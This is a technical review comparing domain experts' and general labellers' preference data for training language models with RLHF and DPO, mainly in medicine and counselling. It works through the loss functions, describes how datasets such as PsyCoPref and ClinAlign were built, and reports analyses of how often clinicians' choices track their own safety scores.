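# Training language models on domain experts' preferences compared with general human feedback in safety-relevant domains

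## Preference training and the two kinds of preference data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust how it behaves, and one of their main tools is preference training. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. The rater is usually a crowd worker, a contractor, a user or another language model. In fields such as medicine, researchers have also asked doctors and therapists to choose between answers or to write the criteria for choosing. It is still unclear whether this makes models safer in those fields, and what drawbacks it has elsewhere.

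Suppose a user writes that she has not slept for days, cannot cope any more, and wants to know how many of her sleeping tablets she can take at once. One answer offers sympathy, the maximum dose from the leaflet and some advice about sleep. A shorter answer leaves out the dose, asks whether she is thinking of harming herself and what else she has taken, and points her to a crisis line. A layperson could reasonably prefer the first because it answers her question, but a clinician may well prefer the second because she could be planning an overdose and because a safe dose depends on what else is in her system.

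A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. If a layperson and a clinician disagree about which answer is better, their labels train the model in opposite directions.

### What makes a domain safety-relevant

The choice of labeller matters most when three conditions all hold: a bad answer can do serious harm, laypeople often cannot tell a bad answer from a good one, and members of a profession can tell the difference using standards the profession maintains. Poetry does not meet the first condition. Directions to a station do not meet the second, because a traveller soon finds out if they are wrong. Programming is a mixed case, because laypeople can usually see when code is broken but not when it has a security flaw.

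Medicine meets all three. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following its advice on cutting down salt. Such cases seem to be rare among the answers researchers have checked. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found generally no major harmful errors, though physicians in one of its studies rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. Patients often liked the extra detail in the models' longer answers.

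In the experiment behind *But it sounded confident*, lay participants often recognised inaccurate medical advice, but they were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. *What's the Difference?* (2026) attributes this to lay users not being trained to weigh competing diagnoses, which leaves them little independent basis for checking a recommendation.

Two small studies bear more directly on what lay preferences would teach a model. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to patient-style questions. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored those answers as more accurate and complete, whereas for Gemini, lay trust tended to rise with physician-rated accuracy. With only fifteen raters, the direction of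 these correlations is unreliable. The similarity of the lay ratings seems more informative, because raters who like everything about equally provide very little training signal, although a forced choice between two answers might have revealed differences that the ratings hid.

The other study, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), presented people in urban India with two chatbots, Verity and Max. Some found Verity's advice to rest "too passive" and wanted an intervention. Overall, 54% preferred Max, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Education made a larger difference. On a scale from 0 (Max) to 1 (Verity), participants with more education averaged 0.64 and those with less averaged 0.28. Laypeople's preferences therefore also vary between groups, so a developer who recruits general labellers is choosing which groups' preferences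 to use.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers, who may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. On factual matters, such as Coyne's example of whether a model has a medication dose right, labellers supply evidence, and those with the relevant expertise should have priority. Tone is different because no fact determines how chatty a model should be. The sleeping-tablet prompt raises both kinds of question. The dose and the risk of overdose are clinical questions, but the right degree of warmth is only partly one, and a labeller has to weigh them all in a single choice between two answers.

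Biology and computer security plausibly meet the three conditions too. But most of the published evidence on expert preferences comes from medicine and mental health, so applying its findings to other fields is an extrapolation.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most preference training starts from an assumption about how choices arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score and that the better-scoring answer wins more often, though not always. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Then the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

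$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

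Nobody observes the hidden score, so developers estimate it. They train a *reward model* $r_\phi$, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

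Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the labellers. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The aim is to maximise

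$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $D$ supplies only the prompts. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is applied only on the training prompts, so it gives weaker protection on other prompts.

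RLHF in this form is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the separate reward model, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They start from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above, for any reward $r$, is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

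$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the language model and its reference model. Call $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive when training has made the answer likelier and negative when training has made it rarer. The loss is then

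$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still enters implicitly through the reference model, which appears here in the denominator of each log-ratio.

### One DPO step, and what the label contributes

Under the clinician's label for the sleeping-tablet pair, the short, questioning answer is $y_w$. This example uses $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. The implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred is therefore 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

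Some way into training, suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it ($e^2$), and gives the rejected answer about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$). The margin inside the logistic function is

$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5$$

The implied preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. The next update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the remaining error, $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$, which is down from 0.5 at the start. If the layperson had labelled the pair, the same model would have a margin of −0.5, a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97, and the update would go in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.62.

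In this calculation, the labeller only decides which answer gets the letter $w$. The clinician may have chosen the second answer because it asks about self-harm, because it withholds the number, or because it asks about other drugs. A hurried crowd worker might choose it because it is shorter. All four labels produce the same loss and the same update, which acts on the full text of both answers. A reason can still become apparent across many pairs if answers that ask about self-harm keep winning regardless of length. A single pair cannot separate asking about self-harm from being shorter, and neither can a data set in which the answers that ask about self-harm are always the shorter ones.

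Labellers can supply more than this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had crowd workers record how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a general data set, wrote out their reasons. When a language model sorted these, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to helpfulness, such as correctness or clarity, and 5.9% mentioned style. The stated reasons may differ from the annotators' actual ones, and the losses above have no term for reasons.

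Preference data doesn't have to come in pairs either. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, using a loss function based on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The method matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, but its labels, like preference pairs, don't record the reason for the judgement.

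### General preference data

General preference data consists of preference pairs on everyday prompts, labeled by crowd workers, contractors, users or a general-purpose model. Two papers from 2022 established this approach.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had entered in OpenAI's test interface. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of prompts, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The team told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For a while,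 contractors also judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, though in medicine such speculation is part of a clinician's job.

Anthropic's version, by Bai and colleagues, relied more on crowdworkers' own judgment. The researchers selected workers by spot-checking their writing and let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced about 80% of the data, and Upwork workers produced most of the rest. They held open-ended conversations with the model and picked the more helpful reply or, in a separate exercise meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness. Workers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, where chance would give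 50%.

Neither team selected workers for professional knowledge, and Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model picked up a similar weakness. In one test, it strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of how American presidential elections work over an answer that simply admitted ignorance, though researchers had written both answers by hand and they were probably unlike anything in its training data. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) object to this hands-off approach. They argue that crowd workers may not know the research on how language models do harm, and they cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which raters judged answers with factual errors less harshly than short or ungrammatical ones.

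Descriptions of current practice are less complete. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that major companies employ teams of full-time annotators. It refers to the cost of "expert annotators", which need not mean practitioners of any field, and proposes collecting preferences from ordinary users instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the developing organisation, and that volunteers on public sites such as Chatbot Arena supply others. *REALM* (2026) describes an earlier stage of training, in which models learn from example answers. Crowd workers of uneven expertise label this data, and most pipelines merge their labels by majority vote, which discards the record of who gave each label. If preference pipelines do the same, a doctor in the crowd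 has no more influence than any other worker.

Language models increasingly label preference data. The idea goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model judges answers against written principles, and Coyne calls such feedback a major new trend. Cost is part of the reason, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that a model ranks answers for a tenth of what people charge. The people who check these labels need not be specialists. For *TaP* (2025), a method of generating general preference data, three doctoral students with interests in computer science labelled 300 pairs to see whether the models' choices matched human ones.

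### Expert-labelled, expert-designed and domain-specific data

The word "expert" covers several arrangements, and published descriptions do not always make clear which one applies.

In *expert-labelled* data, a qualified practitioner chose between the answers. The platform behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) is a nearly pure example. Experts submitted prompts, saw several models' answers side by side in random order and rated each one great, acceptable or unacceptable.

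In *expert-designed* data, experts wrote or checked the criteria and someone else, usually a model, applied them. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025), specialists in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good counselling reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored replies against them. *ProMedical* (2026) also used expert-guided criteria for its 50,000 medical examples. Experts influence this kind of data only through the criteria, and the model's interpretation of them determines which reply in each pair is preferred.

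Some projects fall between the two. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted scoring criteria for 7,034 examples, and physicians refined the criteria for each one.

Preference data is *domain-specific* if its prompts come from one domain, regardless of who labelled it. The medical set in *GEM* (2025) has 3,500 question-and-answer pairs annotated "via experts or heuristic signals", so it is unclear how many of them experts annotated. If a model improves after training on such data, the improvement may come from the medical prompts rather than from experts' judgement.

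Any of these categories of data can be used with either DPO or RLHF, whether the preferences come from crowd workers or clinicians. Zhang and colleagues used their counselling pairs both to train Bradley-Terry reward models and to run DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They also trained the same reward models on a general data set with and without the counselling pairs, so the method stayed fixed while the data changed. Many comparisons are less controlled. If a study compares a model trained on expert data with DPO to a commercial model trained on general data with RLHF, then the data, the algorithm and usually the underlying model all differ, and a win for the first model is little evidence that the experts' preferences helped. Even Zhang and colleagues' more controlled comparison adds new prompts, answers and criteria at the same time. To isolate the effect of expert judgement, a study would need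 practitioners and laypeople to label the same prompts and answers, and then run the same training on each set of labels.

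## How expert preference pairs are made

Making a preference pair involves picking a prompt, getting at least two answers to it, deciding what counts as a good answer, judging the answers by that standard and choosing which of the resulting pairs to keep. The main example here is PsyCoPref, an expert-designed counselling data set, because Zhang and colleagues, who built it, describe every step in some detail. A language model made the choices in all 34,329 training pairs, and therapists checked a sample at the end.

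### Choosing the prompts

Medicine is a small part of general preference data. Lyu and colleagues pooled 103,575 queries from public collections of this data and used GPT-5.1 to identify the medical ones. It labeled 7,034 as medical, or about one in fifteen.

Zhang and colleagues took client messages from seven existing counselling collections, removed duplicates, and dropped any message shorter than 100 characters or longer than 1,000. This left 26,483 messages, averaging 366 characters. The most common topic was anxiety, with 3,714 messages, followed by depression, with 2,859.

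Only 529 messages, or 2%, fall under crisis and safety. Of these, 231 concern self-harm, 154 eating disorders and 144 domestic violence. So even a data set made up entirely of counselling prompts can contain few examples of the situations in which a bad reply does the most damage. The 100-character minimum probably makes this worse, because it excludes short messages such as "I have just taken all my tablets".

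Each PsyCoPref prompt is also a single message that receives a single reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the longer relationship therapy depends on. A different team, led by Yiming Zhang, used longer conversations for their Chinese medical model (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, *IIMedGPT*, 2025). They split each dialogue into parts and had annotators judge the parts separately. They drew 10,000 samples at random from the model's earlier training data and added 5,000 from outside it, so the model would also get feedback on material it had not seen.

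### Generating the answers

For each client message, Zhang and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of twenty and told each to answer as a professional psychotherapist. The pool ranged from models with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used no answers written by therapists, because real sessions are private and therapists vary a good deal in quality.

This limits what the pairs can teach. If all four models overlook a hint of suicidal intent, the best of their answers still becomes a chosen answer, and training on the pair rewards whatever else made it better. Models from developers in non-English-speaking countries also lost more often, so some of the pairs may teach fluent English as much as good counselling.

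Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found a way to reduce this kind of confusion in *Multimodal RewardBench*, a dataset meant for testing reward models, not training them, on questions that combine text and images. For questions of specialist knowledge, they sampled ten answers from the same model, then paired one that reached the right result with one that did not. Because one model wrote both answers, they differ less in style, and correctness is more likely to be what separates them.

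A practitioner's own words can serve as the rejected example in a preference pair. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) wanted a model that would comfort anxious patients as well as inform them. They began with real exchanges from a website where doctors answer questions, often very briefly. For about 50,000 of these, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the information. Tsai and Chen then automatically labelled the rewritten reply as chosen and the doctor's original as rejected, without anyone comparing the two.

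Tsai and Chen trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on these pairs with DPO. They compared this with KTO and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the rewritten replies. DPO produced the most soothing answers. Another language model scored their emotional warmth at 0.67 on average, up from 0.54 for the untrained model. Prompting the untrained model for an emotional response, with no training, already gave 0.64. On word overlap with the doctors' original replies, DPO scored 23.8 and KTO 27.5. All the trained models beat the untrained model's 12.8, so training did not simply remove the medical content, though word overlap is a poor measure of whether advice is sound.

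The sample answers are more informative. One patient described burning and pins and needles in the feet. The model with ordinary fine-tuning said nerve damage was a possible cause and suggested a neurologist and an MRI scan. The DPO model offered an appointment, unspecified "potential treatments" and a lot of reassurance. Another patient feared HIV after an exposure at least three months earlier and had tested negative several times since. The DPO model said it would prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although preventive treatment has to start within about three days of exposure. These are two examples from a very small model, and they cannot show how often such answers occur.

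Tsai and Chen suggest that DPO learned less medicine because both answers in each pair already contained it. This fits how DPO works, since it learns from the differences between the two answers, and the most consistent difference in these pairs was tone. The choice of algorithm matters too, because KTO used the same answers and labels but kept more of the doctors' wording. Still, these pairs label a doctor's plain reply as the wrong one, whichever method is trained on them. If the researchers had instead paired each soothing reply with an equally soothing one that contained a medical error, the pairs would have trained DPO to prefer the medically correct answer.

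### Writing the criteria

The seven principles behind PsyCoPref are more specific than the instructions crowd workers usually get. Four would suit many kinds of assistant: a reply should be empathetic, relevant to the person, clear, and free of harmful content. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are that a reply should help clients explore their own thoughts, support their confidence in making decisions, and suit their stage of change. For example, someone unsure about giving up drinking needs help thinking it over, whereas someone who has already stopped needs help preventing a relapse. A layperson comparing two replies might not consider the client's stage.

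GPT-4o gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 on every principle, and the overall score is the plain average of the seven. That last step has more influence on safety than it might seem. Suppose answer A scores 5 on six principles but 1, the worst possible, on avoiding harm. Answer B scores 5 on everything. Their averages are

$$\frac{6\times 5 + 1}{7} = 4.43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7\times 5}{7} = 5$$

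The gap is 0.57. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the gap was at least 1, so they would drop this pair, even though the two answers differ only on avoiding harm. A third answer, C, might score 5 on avoiding harm and 3 on the other six, for an average of 3.29. The harmful answer A beats C by 1.14, so they would keep that pair, with A as the chosen answer.

Scores this lopsided are probably rare, because an answer that could hurt a client will usually also seem less empathetic and less relevant. But the averaging allows them, and the experts who wrote the principle about harm would have had no say in the outcome. Zhang and colleagues write that the weights of the principles should ideally depend on the clinical case.

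*IIMedGPT* avoids this problem by ranking its criteria, with safety first, then professionalism, then fluency. Safety requires an answer to give accurate and safe medical information, admit where the model lacks knowledge, and decline requests that breach medical ethics. Professionalism covers understanding what the patient wants and asking for missing details. Fluency covers plain explanation and a friendly, consistent manner. If annotators follow the order strictly, they will prefer both B and C to A, however warm or well written A is.

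When annotators apply criteria in a strict order, with safety ahead of usefulness, a slight advantage in safety outweighs a large one in usefulness. An answer that admits ignorance or declines can then win before anyone considers whether it helped. How often this happens depends on how annotators treat small differences.

Lyu and colleagues went further and wrote separate criteria for every question, but only after physicians had chosen the better answer. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 items that a grader could check one by one. One physician reviewed the draft, a second audited the changes, and the list went back for revision until both approved. One round was enough for 75.3% of the questions, and none needed more than three.

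The items therefore contain more information than a preference alone, but they are a model's reconstruction of why the physicians might have chosen as they did. A physician's approval confirms that the items are sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they were the reasons for the original choice.

Because this takes so much of physicians' time, Lyu and colleagues also condensed the items into 119 reusable principles. Which principles apply depends on how urgent the case is, how much is uncertain, whether the user is a professional, and what kind of task it is. For a conditionally urgent case, one principle is to use calm language, give next steps in order, and state clearly when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write criteria for 16,872 more questions that no physician reviewed individually.

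### Labelling

GPT-4o saw all four answers to a PsyCoPref message at once and scored them on one principle at a time, giving a written reason for each score. This is cheap and consistent, but it has two known risks. The first is that GPT-4o was also one of the twenty models that wrote answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, warn that its predecessor, GPT-4, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. The second is that some models' choices depend on the order in which they see the answers. When *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared five models with the unanimous choices of two clinicians, GPT-4.1-mini picked the answer in position A 67.4% of the time on one group of cases. The other four models were within about eight percentage points of an even split.

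Some preference data comes directly from practitioners. For *IIMedGPT*, medical postgraduates or doctors labelled the samples, more than one of them looked at each, and a medical expert settled disagreements. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons, all made by clinicians. Because practitioners read the actual answers, they can react to something that no list of criteria anticipated.

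Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of doctors' and users' labels. Ordinary users had already labelled most of their 7,034 pairs, and three physicians then labelled every pair. The three were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Individual physicians matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time. Doctors therefore seem to share a standard that users lack, but the difference is only six to ten percentage points, and another doctor would often have disagreed with a single doctor's label too. Taking the majority of three removes some of that noise. Because most pairs have both sets of labels, a controlled test of expert judgement would need only two training runs, one on each set.

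Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared how in-house annotators and members of the general public judged 209 pairs of answers on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and similar topics. The in-house annotators were well educated and had gone through several rounds of annotation training. The paper calls them "experts", so its results can be misread as evidence about domain experts. The two groups gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, one group rated the answers equal and the other preferred one.

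The team then picked 85 cases, mainly ones where the two groups had disagreed, and added GPT-4 as a third judge. It matched the trained group on 64% and the public group on 44%. The 64% is not comparable with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, though Yan and colleagues describe it as a drop. The 70% comes from the full set, while the 64% comes from cases selected for being contentious. GPT-4's closer agreement with the trained group on these cases may support using models to label general data, but it is little evidence of whether they can replace a psychiatrist. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

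### Filtering, and what the therapists checked

Four answers to one message can form six pairs, so PsyCoPref's 23,192 training messages could have produced about 139,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept the 34,329 pairs, roughly a quarter, in which the two answers' average scores differed by at least 1 point. For the test set, they considered only the best and worst answers to each message and dropped the 29% of messages for which those two scores were too close.

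The filter makes sense because when GPT-4o scores two answers at 4.1 and 4.3, the order may be little better than chance, and training on it would add noise. Some of the discarded pairs will have contained two equally good replies, so a model would learn nothing useful from comparing them. But the filter also removes hard cases, where one reply is warmer and the other safer, or where a single serious fault spoils an otherwise excellent answer, and these are the pairs on which a practitioner's judgement is most useful.

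This affects how much the validation can show. Two therapists with master's or doctoral degrees labelled 200 pairs drawn at random from the finished data and agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One matched the data set's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. GPT-4o's labels thus agreed with the therapists about as often as the therapists agreed with each other, which is a good result for pairs of this kind.

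However, all 200 pairs had already passed the filter, so the check covered only answers that GPT-4o considered clearly different in quality. It did not cover the three quarters that Zhang and colleagues left out. Crisis messages are 2% of the collection, so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about four. The test pairs passed through the same filter as the training pairs, which also makes high test scores easier to reach.

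Filtering by agreement is also common in general data. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of each pair on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". They kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or if an annotator had called both answers invalid. The remaining pairs had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, compared with 0.47 for Lyu and colleagues' physicians.

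Wang and colleagues' agreement score does not show that their annotators were far more reliable than doctors, because the team removed conflicting judgements before measuring agreement and used a version of kappa that penalises small differences only lightly. Lyu and colleagues kept the contested pairs and took the majority vote. This preserves the difficult cases, but roughly 3,150 pairs on which one of the three physicians dissented have the same kind of label as those on which all three agreed.

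Experts can also filter out samples with faults that an automatic check would miss. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, a program could check the answers to specialist questions against known solutions. Experts then read the reasoning behind the answers and found it flawed in so many correct ones that Yasunaga and colleagues removed 40% of the samples. Without this step, a large share of the chosen answers would have contained bad arguments.

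### Size, cost and coverage

*GEM* estimates that typical RLHF projects use 30,000 to more than 100,000 comparisons. Datasets in which practitioners made each choice tend to be smaller, but those labelled by a model or a fixed rule can reach that range.

| Source | Comparisons | Who or what picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (PsyCoPref) | 34,329 for training, 2,324 for testing | GPT-4o, using principles written with experts |
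| Tsai and Chen | about 50,000 | a fixed rule: the softened rewrite wins |
| *Preferred, Not Safer* | 26,804 | clinicians |
| *IIMedGPT* | 15,000 samples | medical postgraduates or doctors |
| Lyu and colleagues | 7,034 | majority of three physicians |
| Wang and colleagues, science and technology part | 4,918 | annotators with relevant degrees |

Pay rates differ by a factor of ten. Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians $24 an hour, Zhang and colleagues paid their two therapists about $60, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250. Part of the difference is presumably due to where the experts live and how scarce their expertise is.

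The physicians' work for Lyu and colleagues took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. If the time covers the whole process, those 5.4 minutes included three physicians each choosing between two answers and two more rounds of reading for the criteria. Each task would then have taken about a minute, which is quick for reading two full chatbot answers with care. Either the total leaves out some of the work, or the physicians worked fast and their labels may reflect first impressions.

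The two therapists for PsyCoPref received $1,500 each, which also covered their later assessment of the trained model. Having therapists label all the training pairs would have cost about $185,000, at 5.4 minutes a pair and $60 an hour. This saving is why researchers use experts to write and check criteria and leave the labelling to a model. With the extra money, therapists could have judged the pairs in which GPT-4o could not rank one response above the other, if the researchers had kept those pairs.

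Coverage outside health care is harder to assess. The public dataset HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, including 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 8,857 on code. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM pairs and work experience in software engineering for the code pairs. But Wang and colleagues removed prompts and answers that involved harmful or illegal content, which probably took out most of the requests where a biologist or security specialist would have had to judge danger. The additional instructions for code covered comments and coding style, neither of which would lead an annotator to look for a security flaw.

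*Multimodal RewardBench* recruited experts in 30 subjects, including business and medicine, for exam-style questions. Its safety questions, which concern social bias and hateful images, use labels from existing data sets. Neither collection can replace pairs in which practising lawyers, biosafety officers or security analysts weigh the risks of an answer. Developers may well have such data. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, directly or through contractors, so the published sets are probably only part of what exists.

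## What an expert's choice between two answers says about safety

Developers who pay clinicians to choose between answers usually assume that clinicians will pick the safer one. If clinicians often choose for other reasons, a model trained on their choices will learn those reasons too. The choices alone are not enough to test this assumption, but in *Preferred, Not Safer*, many of the clinicians who compared answers also scored both for safety.

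### Clinicians' choices against their own safety scores

The comparisons come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a clinician-led platform. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries contributed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 language models. The 9,236 prompts range from short questions to patient histories, with a median length of 46 words. A clinician sees two answers and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them.

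Clinicians also score answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −2 means the answer is dangerous or materially misleading, and −1 means it has notable problems, such as omitting a key constraint. A score of 0 is mixed, +1 is good with minor issues, and +2 is strong. *Preferred, Not Safer* treats two criteria as critical to safety: harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts, in line with current guidelines).

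For criterion $k$, let $s_k(y)$ be the score of answer $y$. The difference between the chosen and the rejected answer is

$$\Delta_k = s_k(y_w) - s_k(y_l)$$

The *safety contradiction rate* is the share of comparisons in which $\Delta_k$ is negative, meaning that the clinician chose the answer they had scored lower. The *safety non-informativeness rate* is the share in which $\Delta_k$ is negative or zero, so it also counts ties. The team calculated both rates on 5,168 comparisons with complete data, although only about 3,800 of these had scores for clinical reasoning and uncertainty. The last two columns below come from subtraction.

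| Criterion | Chosen answer worse | Chosen answer no better | Tied | Chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer that they considered more harmful. They gave the two answers different harmlessness scores in 58% of comparisons, and in those they chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58). The paper's subtitle calls preference "a poor proxy for clinical safety", which seems too strong for these figures. The bigger limitation is that the answers tied on harmlessness in the other 42% of comparisons, so those choices give a model no information about which answer is less harmful. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of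 the four criteria.

How much a tie matters depends on the score the two answers share. Either answer is safe to learn from if both score +2, but if both score −1, training on the pair makes a flawed answer more likely. The two rates count these cases alike. A five-point scale also hides small differences, so some of the ties may not be exact.

The 4.0% figure could be too low because the same person chose between the answers and scored them. A clinician who already likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Scoring for harm may also make clinicians think about safety more than they would in an ordinary labelling job, where they would only pick the answer they prefer.

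### What else the choices followed

To find out what drove the choices, the team fitted logistic regressions that predict which answer the clinician prefers from differences between the two. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the model does no better than a coin flip and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. The pseudo-$R^2$ is easier to interpret when converted, as it is here, to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the regression gives to the clinician's actual choice.

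| Differences used to predict the choice | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

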